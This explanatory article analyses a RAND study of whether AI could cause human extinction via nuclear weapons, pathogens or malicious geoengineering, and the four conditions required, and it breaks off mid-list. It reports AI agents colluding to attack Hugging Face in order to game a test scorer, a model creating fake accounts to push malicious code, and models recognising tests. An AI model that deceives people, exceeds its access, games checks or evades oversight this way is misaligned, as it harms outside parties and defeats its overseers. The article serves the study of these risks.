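# What an AI would need to cause human extinction: the four conditions in Michael Vermeer's RAND study

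## What the RAND team asked and what it found

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. In it, Michael J. D. Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human if it tried, using nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate overheating of the climate. They judged that this would be very hard but not impossible. They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical and computer systems, the ability to persuade humans and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

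Scholars of human extinction treat AI as one of several possible causes. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, lists it with nuclear weapons, engineered biology and climate change, and says extinction may seem unlikely but remains possible. The idea reached a wider public through a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of people signed it, including the chief executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The statement appeared in May 2023, as both *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* record, although Vermeer dates it to 2024 in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his Scientific American article about the RAND project.

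That statement was Vermeer's starting point. He is a senior physical scientist at RAND who studies the security risks of emerging technologies, and he doubted the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war because those dangers seemed to him more real and tangible than "AI doom". RAND made its name during the Cold War with strategies for preventing nuclear catastrophe, and Vermeer writes that its staff take large threats seriously. He therefore proposed a project to find out whether the threat from AI should be taken as seriously. The team was a scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician. Lathrop and Moon had contributed to RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks, Lathrop on artificial intelligence and Moon on nuclear war.

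### The hypothesis and the method

The team set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. The reasoning was that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to eliminate with any tools it might have.

A claim of this form is much easier to refute than to establish. One scenario in which an AI could conclusively kill everyone would refute it, but even a hundred failed scenarios would not prove it, because the next one might work. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to the three methods the team examined. This objection is sound against anyone who takes a failed scenario as evidence of safety, but it does not apply to a scenario that succeeds.

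The RAND team defined an extinction threat as something that could kill every human, as distinct from a catastrophe or social collapse that leaves survivors. An event that fell short of this definition could still kill billions of people. The team asked only whether an AI's attempt to exterminate humanity could succeed, not whether an AI would ever make one. The Existential Risk Observatory, otherwise a severe critic of the study, approves of this choice, because a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous whether its own aims had gone wrong or a malicious person was directing it.

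The team also did not try to estimate the probability of extinction. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes it by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but Vermeer and his colleagues doubted, with good reason, that such figures help anyone to make policy or reduce the risk. No scientific method exists for working out the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and some people who estimate the likelihood of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. The largest survey of AI researchers also combined extinction with other outcomes. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, just over half of more than 2,500 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent to a loss of human control that causes extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the result doesn't show how many of them had extinction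 in mind. A scenario worked through step by step is also more useful to a government than a percentage, because it identifies the materials, machines and people that an attack would depend on and that the government could guard.

The team accordingly took three dangers that people commonly regard as existential, namely nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, and analysed how an AI might exploit each of them. (The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), an article that quotes the report at length, calls this wargaming, but what Vermeer describes is analysis.)

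### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer and his colleagues considered three routes by which AI might bring about a nuclear strike. A government might deliberately build AI models into its nuclear decision-making. False messages about an adversary's intentions, or manipulated technical data and signals, might deceive the people in charge into ordering an attack. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control in a future when safeguards are weak, most probably through computer networks rather than physical access.

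The Existential Risk Observatory reads the report as treating both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. Vermeer nonetheless rules out extinction by nuclear weapons because their effects are too limited. Nine countries hold somewhat more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, the explosions would not kill everyone directly, because humans are too numerous and too dispersed. Detonations over the areas with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland. Some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when soot blocks sunlight), and they might rebuild the species.

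Recent research supports this conclusion less strongly than its wording suggests. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* rated nuclear conflict with nuclear famine as one of only two threats with "extinction potential" between now and 2100, although at a low probability. Saying that a threat could cause extinction is a weaker claim than showing how it would, but the rating is hard to reconcile with the view that no plausible path exists. It is safer to read the RAND finding as a judgement that survivors are likely.

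### Pathogens

Natural plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without ending human society. An engineered pandemic might be far worse, but Vermeer estimates that the species needs only a few thousand survivors to continue. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, over a hundred times that minimum.

If the world has *N* people and the species needs at least *M* survivors to recover, extinction requires that a share greater than 1 − *M*/*N* die. With *N* at about 8.2 billion and *M* at 5,000, that threshold is 99.99994 percent.

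| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 |
| 99.99994 percent | about 5,000 |

Under Vermeer's assumption, a catastrophe that killed less than about 99.9999 percent of people would leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. The assumption is rough, because five thousand survivors spread across fifty places with no contact between them would not form a single population. The species might therefore need a larger total.

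These percentages refer to everyone alive, including people never exposed to the pathogen, so isolated communities are the main obstacle. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But even if every infected person died, the disease would have to reach all but one in every 1.6 million people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. One island of 5,000 people that closed its harbour in time would be enough to defeat the attempt, and communities would certainly try to isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. Making the disease more lethal would therefore do little to help the attacker.

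According to the report, an AI would first have to be capable of every step from acquiring and designing pathogens to deploying them. It would then need to find and kill isolated groups after much of the infrastructure it relied on had stopped working. The team could not determine whether this amounts to a likely extinction risk, but would not rule it out. The *Lancet* commission's view is compatible with this. Dockrill reports that the other threat it labelled as having "extinction potential" was malicious AI, including AI used to create new bioweapons.

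### Malicious geoengineering

Ordinary climate change does not meet the study's standard, even if an AI accelerated it. People would move to whatever places remained habitable, at the poles if necessary. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, an attacker would have to release something with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide. The team called this malicious geoengineering, which means altering the climate to do harm.

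Industry can produce sufficiently potent greenhouse gases at scale, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic manufactured every year, would heat the Earth until no environment suitable for humans was left. Moving to the poles or sealing off an island would not help survivors, since the whole planet would warm. Dispersal protects people from warheads and infection but not from this warming, which largely explains why the team took this scenario more seriously than the other two.

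Producing so much gas without being stopped would be difficult. International monitoring exists, and the plan would need a chemical industry working at very large scale while keeping its purpose secret. Production on that scale could not happen by accident. According to the passages from the report in The Sociable, an AI would have to conceal its intent, its actions and their effects.

### How the verdicts compare

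The three verdicts differ in strength, and Vermeer's article does not always match the report's wording.

| Scenario | The report, as quoted in The Sociable | Vermeer's article in Scientific American |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" | Would most likely fall short of extinction |
| Pathogens | Likelihood undetermined, but "we cannot rule out the possibility" | "a plausible extinction threat" |
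| Malicious geoengineering | "a true extinction threat", but AI's part in it is "unclear" | A few hundred megatons would suffice, if an AI evaded monitoring and organised production |

Vermeer's article is firmer than the report on pathogens and geoengineering. It describes pathogens as a plausible threat, where the report leaves the risk undetermined, and it omits the report's uncertainty about what an AI would contribute to geoengineering. The article is more cautious on nuclear weapons, using "most likely" and "probably" where the report finds no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with them. The report deserves more weight where the two conflict, since the article is a short opinion piece for general readers. Even the Existential Risk Observatory considers the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's article.

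The team calls the geoengineering scenario "a potential falsification" of the hypothesis. "Potential" is the right word because the hypothesis was about AI. The scenario shows that enough gas could kill everyone, but people with a large chemical industry could in principle use this method without AI. To refute the hypothesis outright, the team would have had to show what an AI adds, such as an ability to coordinate factories or deceive inspectors better than any human conspiracy could. It did not settle that point. Vermeer concludes only that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone, and he adds that humans do not need its help to destroy themselves.

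In both versions, the team concluded that extinction would have to be deliberate. It did not consider extinction plausible in any of the three scenarios unless some actor was seeking it, and even that actor would face severe constraints.

### Combined methods and weakened survivors

Assessing each method separately may understate the danger because, as the report acknowledges, a capable adversary might realistically combine several. In its example, a pathogen might not have to remain more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons, which are not an extinction threat on their own, struck any surviving population centres.

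How much this helps the attacker depends on where the survivors are. Some 12,000 warheads could reach one percent of humanity, or 82 million people, if they had gathered in a few hundred towns, but if they had scattered into villages, islands and mountains, their dispersal would protect them, as it would in a purely nuclear attack. Combining a pathogen with nuclear weapons therefore means that the pathogen can be less lethal, but reaching the most isolated communities is still the hardest part of the task.

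The team also doubted that survivors would be safe even if there were enough of them to restore the species. A small population living among the ruins of its society would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could stay high. Recovery is possible from a few thousand people, but a drought or an ordinary epidemic could still wipe out a group of that size. The report also allows that pockets of survivors could adapt to harsh conditions and begin again.

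### The four conditions

The team derived its conditions from what the scenarios demanded. For pathogens, the requirements that The Sociable quotes are the objective of causing extinction, a robust way of acting on the physical world, and survival without human maintainers. For geoengineering they are large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and, once more, the objective. In general terms, the report holds that a true extinction threat in any of the three scenarios would require an AI to have:

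1. "The objective to cause human extinction", since none of the scenarios could plausibly happen by accident.
2. "The ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems", meaning machinery run by software, such as a power grid, a chemical plant, a drone or a robot.
3. "The ability to persuade or deceive humans to take actions and avoid detection", for as long as the plan needs either their help or their ignorance.
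4. "The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers", the people who keep its power, hardware and networks running.

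## An objective to cause extinction and control of physical systems

The RAND report's first condition is that an AI has human extinction as its objective. An objective here is the outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. It requires neither consciousness nor hatred. A chess program, for example, pursues checkmate without resenting its opponent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about catastrophic risk in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They consider whether AI will "hate humanity" a distraction, and think it more useful to ask which objective a system pursues, which actions it can take and whether people could still intervene.

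### Where the objective could come from

Someone could deliberately give an AI the objective of causing human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists malice among the ways people might release an AI that humanity could not survive. But its example is a military or terrorist organisation that builds such a system hoping to control it and threaten its enemies, and such an organisation does not want its own members to die. Deliberately setting extinction as the objective requires a person or group that wants everyone dead, themselves included, and has access to a very capable system.

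Training could also produce the objective by accident. Developers adjust a modern AI system until it scores well in training rather than writing its goals line by line, so the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they intended. Critch and Krueger use the term "unrecognized misalignment" for cases where developers fail to notice such a difference before it is too late, and they add that the system might deceive developers about it. This kind of mistake is much more likely to produce an objective that ignores human survival than one that specifically aims to end it, because there are far more goals of the first kind.

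An AI could also adopt extinction as a means to another end. Resources, freedom of action and continued operation help with almost any task, so a system that plans ahead may favour actions that secure them, and people who can switch it off are an obstacle. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this argument only in a conditional form, since it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Preventing interference also requires much less than extinction. An AI would need to disable governments, armies and engineers, but it would gain very little from killing the people of a remote fishing village unless it treated any survivors as a future threat.

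In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone might create an AI with all four required capabilities "perhaps even unintentionally". The two statements are consistent because the AI would have to pursue extinction deliberately even if its developers had created that objective by mistake.

### Why the study requires it

The team includes an objective to cause extinction as a condition because each scenario requires so much purposeful work. A laboratory accident might start a pandemic, but finding survivors in isolated communities would take a deliberate search. A false alarm could likewise start a nuclear war, but the team expects some people to survive one, so somebody would have to kill the rest on purpose.

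The report's argument about geoengineering is different and weaker. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, nobody could release enough gas unintentionally, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. This shows that the concealment would be deliberate, but not that its purpose would be extinction. A factory owner who hides toxic waste from inspectors acts deliberately but may not want anyone to die. An AI with a production target could likewise hide its emissions to keep inspectors from closing the plant. It would only have to be indifferent to the warming. The best defence of the report's claim is that no ordinary product requires several hundred megatons of such gases, but that is true of the present economy, and the critics have a different one in mind.

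### Extinction as a side effect

Critch and Krueger argued early on that AI could cause human extinction without any person or machine aiming at it. They define "prepotent AI" as technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and which no group of humans could stop or reverse even if all of them agreed to try. They observe that people can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation, oxygen, water and food, whereas machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Many large changes to the planet would breach at least one of those limits if they continued for long enough.

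Any particular way for the Earth to become uninhabitable may be unlikely, but there are many ways it could happen. Suppose there were twenty independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of avoiding all twenty would be about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one occurs. Critch and Krueger give no such figures, but their "Human Fragility Argument" has this form. They conclude that a prepotent AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable if people deployed it without any effort to make it safe. They compare the process to a virus killing its host. The virus is not more intelligent than its host and does not intend to harm it, but the host dies because the virus takes its cells apart to copy itself.

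Their most concrete scenario is a machine economy. Companies run entirely by AI would spread through finance, manufacturing and supply chains, and then into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they could trade with one another and expand without human workers or customers. People would then have no bargaining power. The companies' resource use and waste would endanger human life by default, and nobody would be responsible for making the economy safe because it wasn't built as a whole by anyone.

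Later papers describe how AI could cause extinction without having that as an objective. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), solar panels and other equipment for machines replace farmland because they are more profitable. Pollution that does not harm machines builds up, robots kill the people who resist violently, and most of the others starve. The taxonomy does not classify this scenario as intentional, but it would count a catastrophe as intentional if the killers meant to destroy only part of humanity and nearly everyone died, which would not require the objective to cause extinction that RAND describes.

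These accounts also have gaps. Mass starvation might leave survivors, and the RAND definition requires that everyone die. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that catastrophe needs no hostile intent, but insist that an argument for extinction must also explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. Critch and Krueger assume from the start that humans cannot stop the process, since this is part of their definition of "prepotent". They also compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be uninhabitable, but engineers do not choose their systems at random. They concede that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, but do not estimate how much would be enough.

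The RAND study nevertheless does not answer the view that AI could cause extinction as a side effect. All three of its scenarios are attacks, and the report limits its conclusion about intent to "the three scenarios examined in this study". An attack needs follow-up because it happens once and leaves survivors, whereas an economy that kept expanding would eventually reach the places where they lived, even if nothing was searching for them. The geoengineering scenario comes closest to this view, because a hot enough planet would kill everyone without any pursuit of survivors. The report rules out an unintended version because the AI would have to hide from human observers, but it would have no need to hide if they could not stop it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people could still intervene, which is also the basis of the wider objection about loss of control. The study supports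 the first condition well for attacks on a humanity that can still defend itself, but does not show that the condition holds for every way AI might cause extinction.

### What an AI would have to control

The second condition is the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, the software-run machinery that would do the damage. Integration doesn't have to involve hacking, since a government could itself connect an AI model to its nuclear forces. Vermeer's own wording is narrower. He writes that the AI would have to gain control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for chemical manufacturing.

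| Scenario | What the AI would need to control or influence | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Launch authority, the launch systems, or the information leaders act on | Long enough for a decision to launch |
| Pathogens | Laboratory work, delivery, and some means of reaching isolated communities | Through development, release and the pursuit of survivors |
| Malicious geoengineering | Chemical manufacturing on a very large scale | Until it had made and released enough gas |

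An AI would need the least physical control to use nuclear weapons. Governments have already built them and keep them ready. If an AI deceived a country's leaders into ordering a launch, officers would carry it out, and the AI would not need to control the weapons itself.

Geoengineering is at the other extreme. If an attacker needed 300 megatons of gas and took ten years to make it, its factories would have to produce about 82,000 tonnes every day, and it would have to keep them supplied and maintained throughout. A single intrusion into a plant's computers would achieve very little. The team considers geoengineering the scenario most capable of killing everyone, but it also requires the most machinery for the longest time. The weapons that an AI could most easily set off would, in the team's judgement, leave survivors.

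### Human help or robots

To use pathogens, an AI would need someone or something to do the manual work. According to the report, an AI could act on the physical world only with "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". A generally capable robot can handle many different manual tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, unlike a welding arm or a robot vacuum cleaner.

The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI would not have to wait for such robots, because it could hire people or persuade them to help, using money taken from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges if necessary. Another critic of the study thinks that existing drones are good enough to spread a disease, and that an AI could direct large numbers of them itself or through human accomplices.

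The first reply is partly beside the point, since the sentence quoted above already accepts human help as an alternative to robots. It is still a useful correction for anyone reassured by the present shortage of capable robots. An AI without such robots would have to achieve much of the second condition, control of physical systems, through the third, persuasion.

Hired help would also fail at the stage the team considers hardest, which is finding and killing the last isolated groups. An AI could pay people for laboratory work, transport and factory labour while banks and shops were open, but after society collapsed, most of those workers would be dead and the rest would have every reason to stop. Drones would help with delivery, but they cannot do laboratory work, and somebody has to load, charge and repair them. An AI might therefore begin an attack with people and drones, but finishing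 it would probably require machines that could do most of what people do.

### Robots and the defences against them

Four months after the extinction study, Vermeer and Lathrop published a related paper with two other RAND researchers (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* reports that millions of self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots are already in use, and that market projections show the total rising steeply during the 2020s. It warns that a hostile state, or an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can), might exploit a flaw common to many of these machines to command them all at once. The most dangerous would be robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model, which might be "one software update or hack away" from a kind of insurgency.

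The paper analyses trends and imagined attacks, and its authors tested no robots. In their most detailed example, an attack on a large port complex puts a million people at risk and disrupts a third of American container shipping capacity. That would be a national disaster but far short of extinction. The headline numbers also overstate the machinery available to an AI. As the authors point out, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid, and the market for humanoids was still at an early stage. They propose giving each robot only the hardware its job requires, allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and fitting robots with receivers for an emergency shutdown signal.

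*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that Vermeer co-wrote, describes four two-hour tabletop exercises in which 50 current and former officials and analysts advised the US president during a fictional crisis. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators traced it to uncontrolled AI agents, which had begun to take over factories. The participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down only the dangerous ones, and many thought that existing capabilities would not be enough. Because the designers wrote the AI's powers into the script, the exercises are evidence of poor preparation, but not that an AI could do these things.

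### The attack on Hugging Face

Better evidence of what AI agents can reach comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof, but an oversight had made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

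Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined in even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators warn that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI tools because the transcripts were so long, and that their data missed a small part of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary that the extent of the security breach was outside the investigation's scope.

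The incident bears on both conditions. AI agents harmed an outside party as a means to another goal, without being told to, although that goal was a high test score, which is very far from an objective of extinction. Hundreds of agents also coordinated for days and broke into systems they had not been given access to. However, everything they reached was digital. The investigators describe no control over machinery, and an agent inside a chemical company's network would still need raw materials, working equipment and people or robots to run the plant.

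### Novices in the laboratory

A randomised trial tested one form of the human route, in which an AI guides people who have no laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They let 77 participants use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

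Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did make more progress, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

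The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which made the tasks easier than a real project. But the result may understate the danger in other ways. The models used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as a worst case, partly because future users may have better tools, including automated laboratory equipment. The trial also didn't include people who already have the skills, whom an AI with money could try to hire instead of training beginners.

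## Persuading humans, hiding, and surviving without them

The third condition is that the AI can persuade people to take the actions its plan requires and hide the plan from anyone who could stop it. An AI that hired skilled people would still have to get them to do what it wanted without letting them find out why. An AI may not need persuasion and concealment equally. With enough capable robots, for example, it would need secrecy but little human help.

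### Two wordings of the condition

The report's phrase "persuade or deceive" includes deception as a way of getting help. Vermeer's article in Scientific American mentions only persuasion, but it adds that the AI must hide its actions for long enough to succeed. The report's wording doesn't specify how long.

The report's wording is more realistic about how an AI would get help. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Hardly anyone would accept honest reasons for helping to kill everyone, including themselves. An AI would therefore have to deceive most of its helpers, for instance by letting factory workers believe they were filling an ordinary order. Recruitment would then depend on hiding the AI's purpose, because any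 helper who discovered it could report it.

Vermeer's time limit matters because the scenarios differ widely in how long the AI must keep its secret. A lie that leads to a nuclear launch has to fool people only until the order goes out. A pathogen attack has to stay hidden until the release, after which the outbreak reveals it. Malicious geoengineering depends on concealment the most because large-scale chemical production would take years, and inspectors or governments could halt it at any point. Its effects would be especially hard to hide, since scientists measure the atmosphere continuously and would notice either the gas or the warming.

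In the nuclear scenario, the AI would use disinformation. The report calls misleading messages "soft" disinformation and falsified technical data or signals "hard" disinformation. The AI would aim both at the few people with authority over nuclear weapons, so it would not need to sway a whole population, but it would have to mislead people who have advisers and other sources of information.

### How persuasive AI is

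*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

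The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

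The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were inaccurate.

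In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on willingness to donate after about four and a half months. An AI that needed accomplices for years would have to keep persuading them.

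The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study and were willing to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot changes people's opinions when they do not know it is trying to. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

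This result weakens one of the critics' suggestions. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI might manipulate social and traditional media so thoroughly that people would not resist it at all. It quotes the historian Yuval Harari's warning that people will kill and die for illusions. History supports Harari, but the covert chatbot had very little influence. The chatbot argued about only one policy, though, and its users could still read and hear whatever they liked, so the experiment provides little evidence about an AI that controlled most of what people saw.

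Real-world evidence is also thin. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if superhuman persuasion worked in practice, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Tadepalli finds none. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to observe, so this absence is only moderately reassuring.

### Deceiving people with false information

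Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested deception more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative than those that debunked one, and reported more trust in AI after talking to them.

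The same experiments revealed some protections. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused the task. These protections would help less in the nuclear scenario, because an AI trying to start a war would not follow an instruction to be accurate, and a correction would be useless after the missiles were launched.

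Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them. He argues that the assistant will block persuasive attacks much as a filter blocks spam. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out this argument, which LeCun made in a podcast interview. The defence could work well against a single rogue system. It would fail if the assistants shared the attacker's objective or if the attacker could take them over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can cooperate against an outside target.

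### From changing an opinion to recruiting an accomplice

Shifting someone's opinion on a policy question by a few points is very far from recruiting them into a plan to kill people. The donation experiment comes closest because it measured an action, but the action cost at most £1, and most people think well of a children's charity. A harmful plan would require people to act against their own interests and conscience, often for months, and to tell nobody, which none of these experiments tested.

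Secrecy becomes harder as the number of knowing accomplices grows. Suppose each accomplice independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting the authorities. With 100 accomplices, the chance that none would is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 1,000, it falls to roughly 1 in 23,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an AI that needed a large workforce could not rely on converting people to its cause.

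Average effects may still understate the danger. An AI could talk to millions of people and recruit only the few who were most receptive. It could also divide the work so that hardly anyone understood the whole. Seeming like a plausible employer would then matter more than being exceptionally persuasive, since businesses already get people to do work whose final purpose they never learn. This could supply labour for the early stages of an attack, but only until outsiders worked out what the tasks were for.

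### Concealment and the UK AI Security Institute incident

An AI with a dangerous objective would first have to hide it from its developers, who test models before releasing them. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. A model that can recognise a test could behave well whenever it believed someone was checking, although recognising a test is not in itself deception.

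AI agents have also deceived people during evaluations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how, in 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

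The test conditions made this behaviour easier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and that the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The model was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers warn that such invalid justifications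 could make models harder to monitor.

For the third condition, the incident shows that an AI will deceive a stranger to complete a task, even without a hostile objective, but not that the deception works. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code. The institute found no real-world harm, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. However, investigators can study only deceptions that someone detects, so known incidents cannot show how often concealment succeeds.

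Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved the models or because the models realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If they realised it, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in real use.

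Geoengineering would require far more than any of this. A model can create a fake account in moments without any materials, but a chemical industry needs deliveries, energy, buildings and staff, which leave traces for years. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would have to become much better at hiding its actions and evading oversight before the worst fears could come true.

### What happens when the maintainers die

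The fourth condition is self-sufficiency, the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Vermeer's reason for including it is that an AI would still have work to do after society began to collapse, because some people would have survived the first attack. The attack itself could destroy the AI's ability to do that work:

1. A pandemic or war kills the people who run power stations, electricity grids and fuel deliveries, or drives them from their posts.
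2. The power fails. Data centres switch to backup generators, which stop when their fuel runs out.
3. Cooling systems, network links and computers break down, and nobody repairs them.
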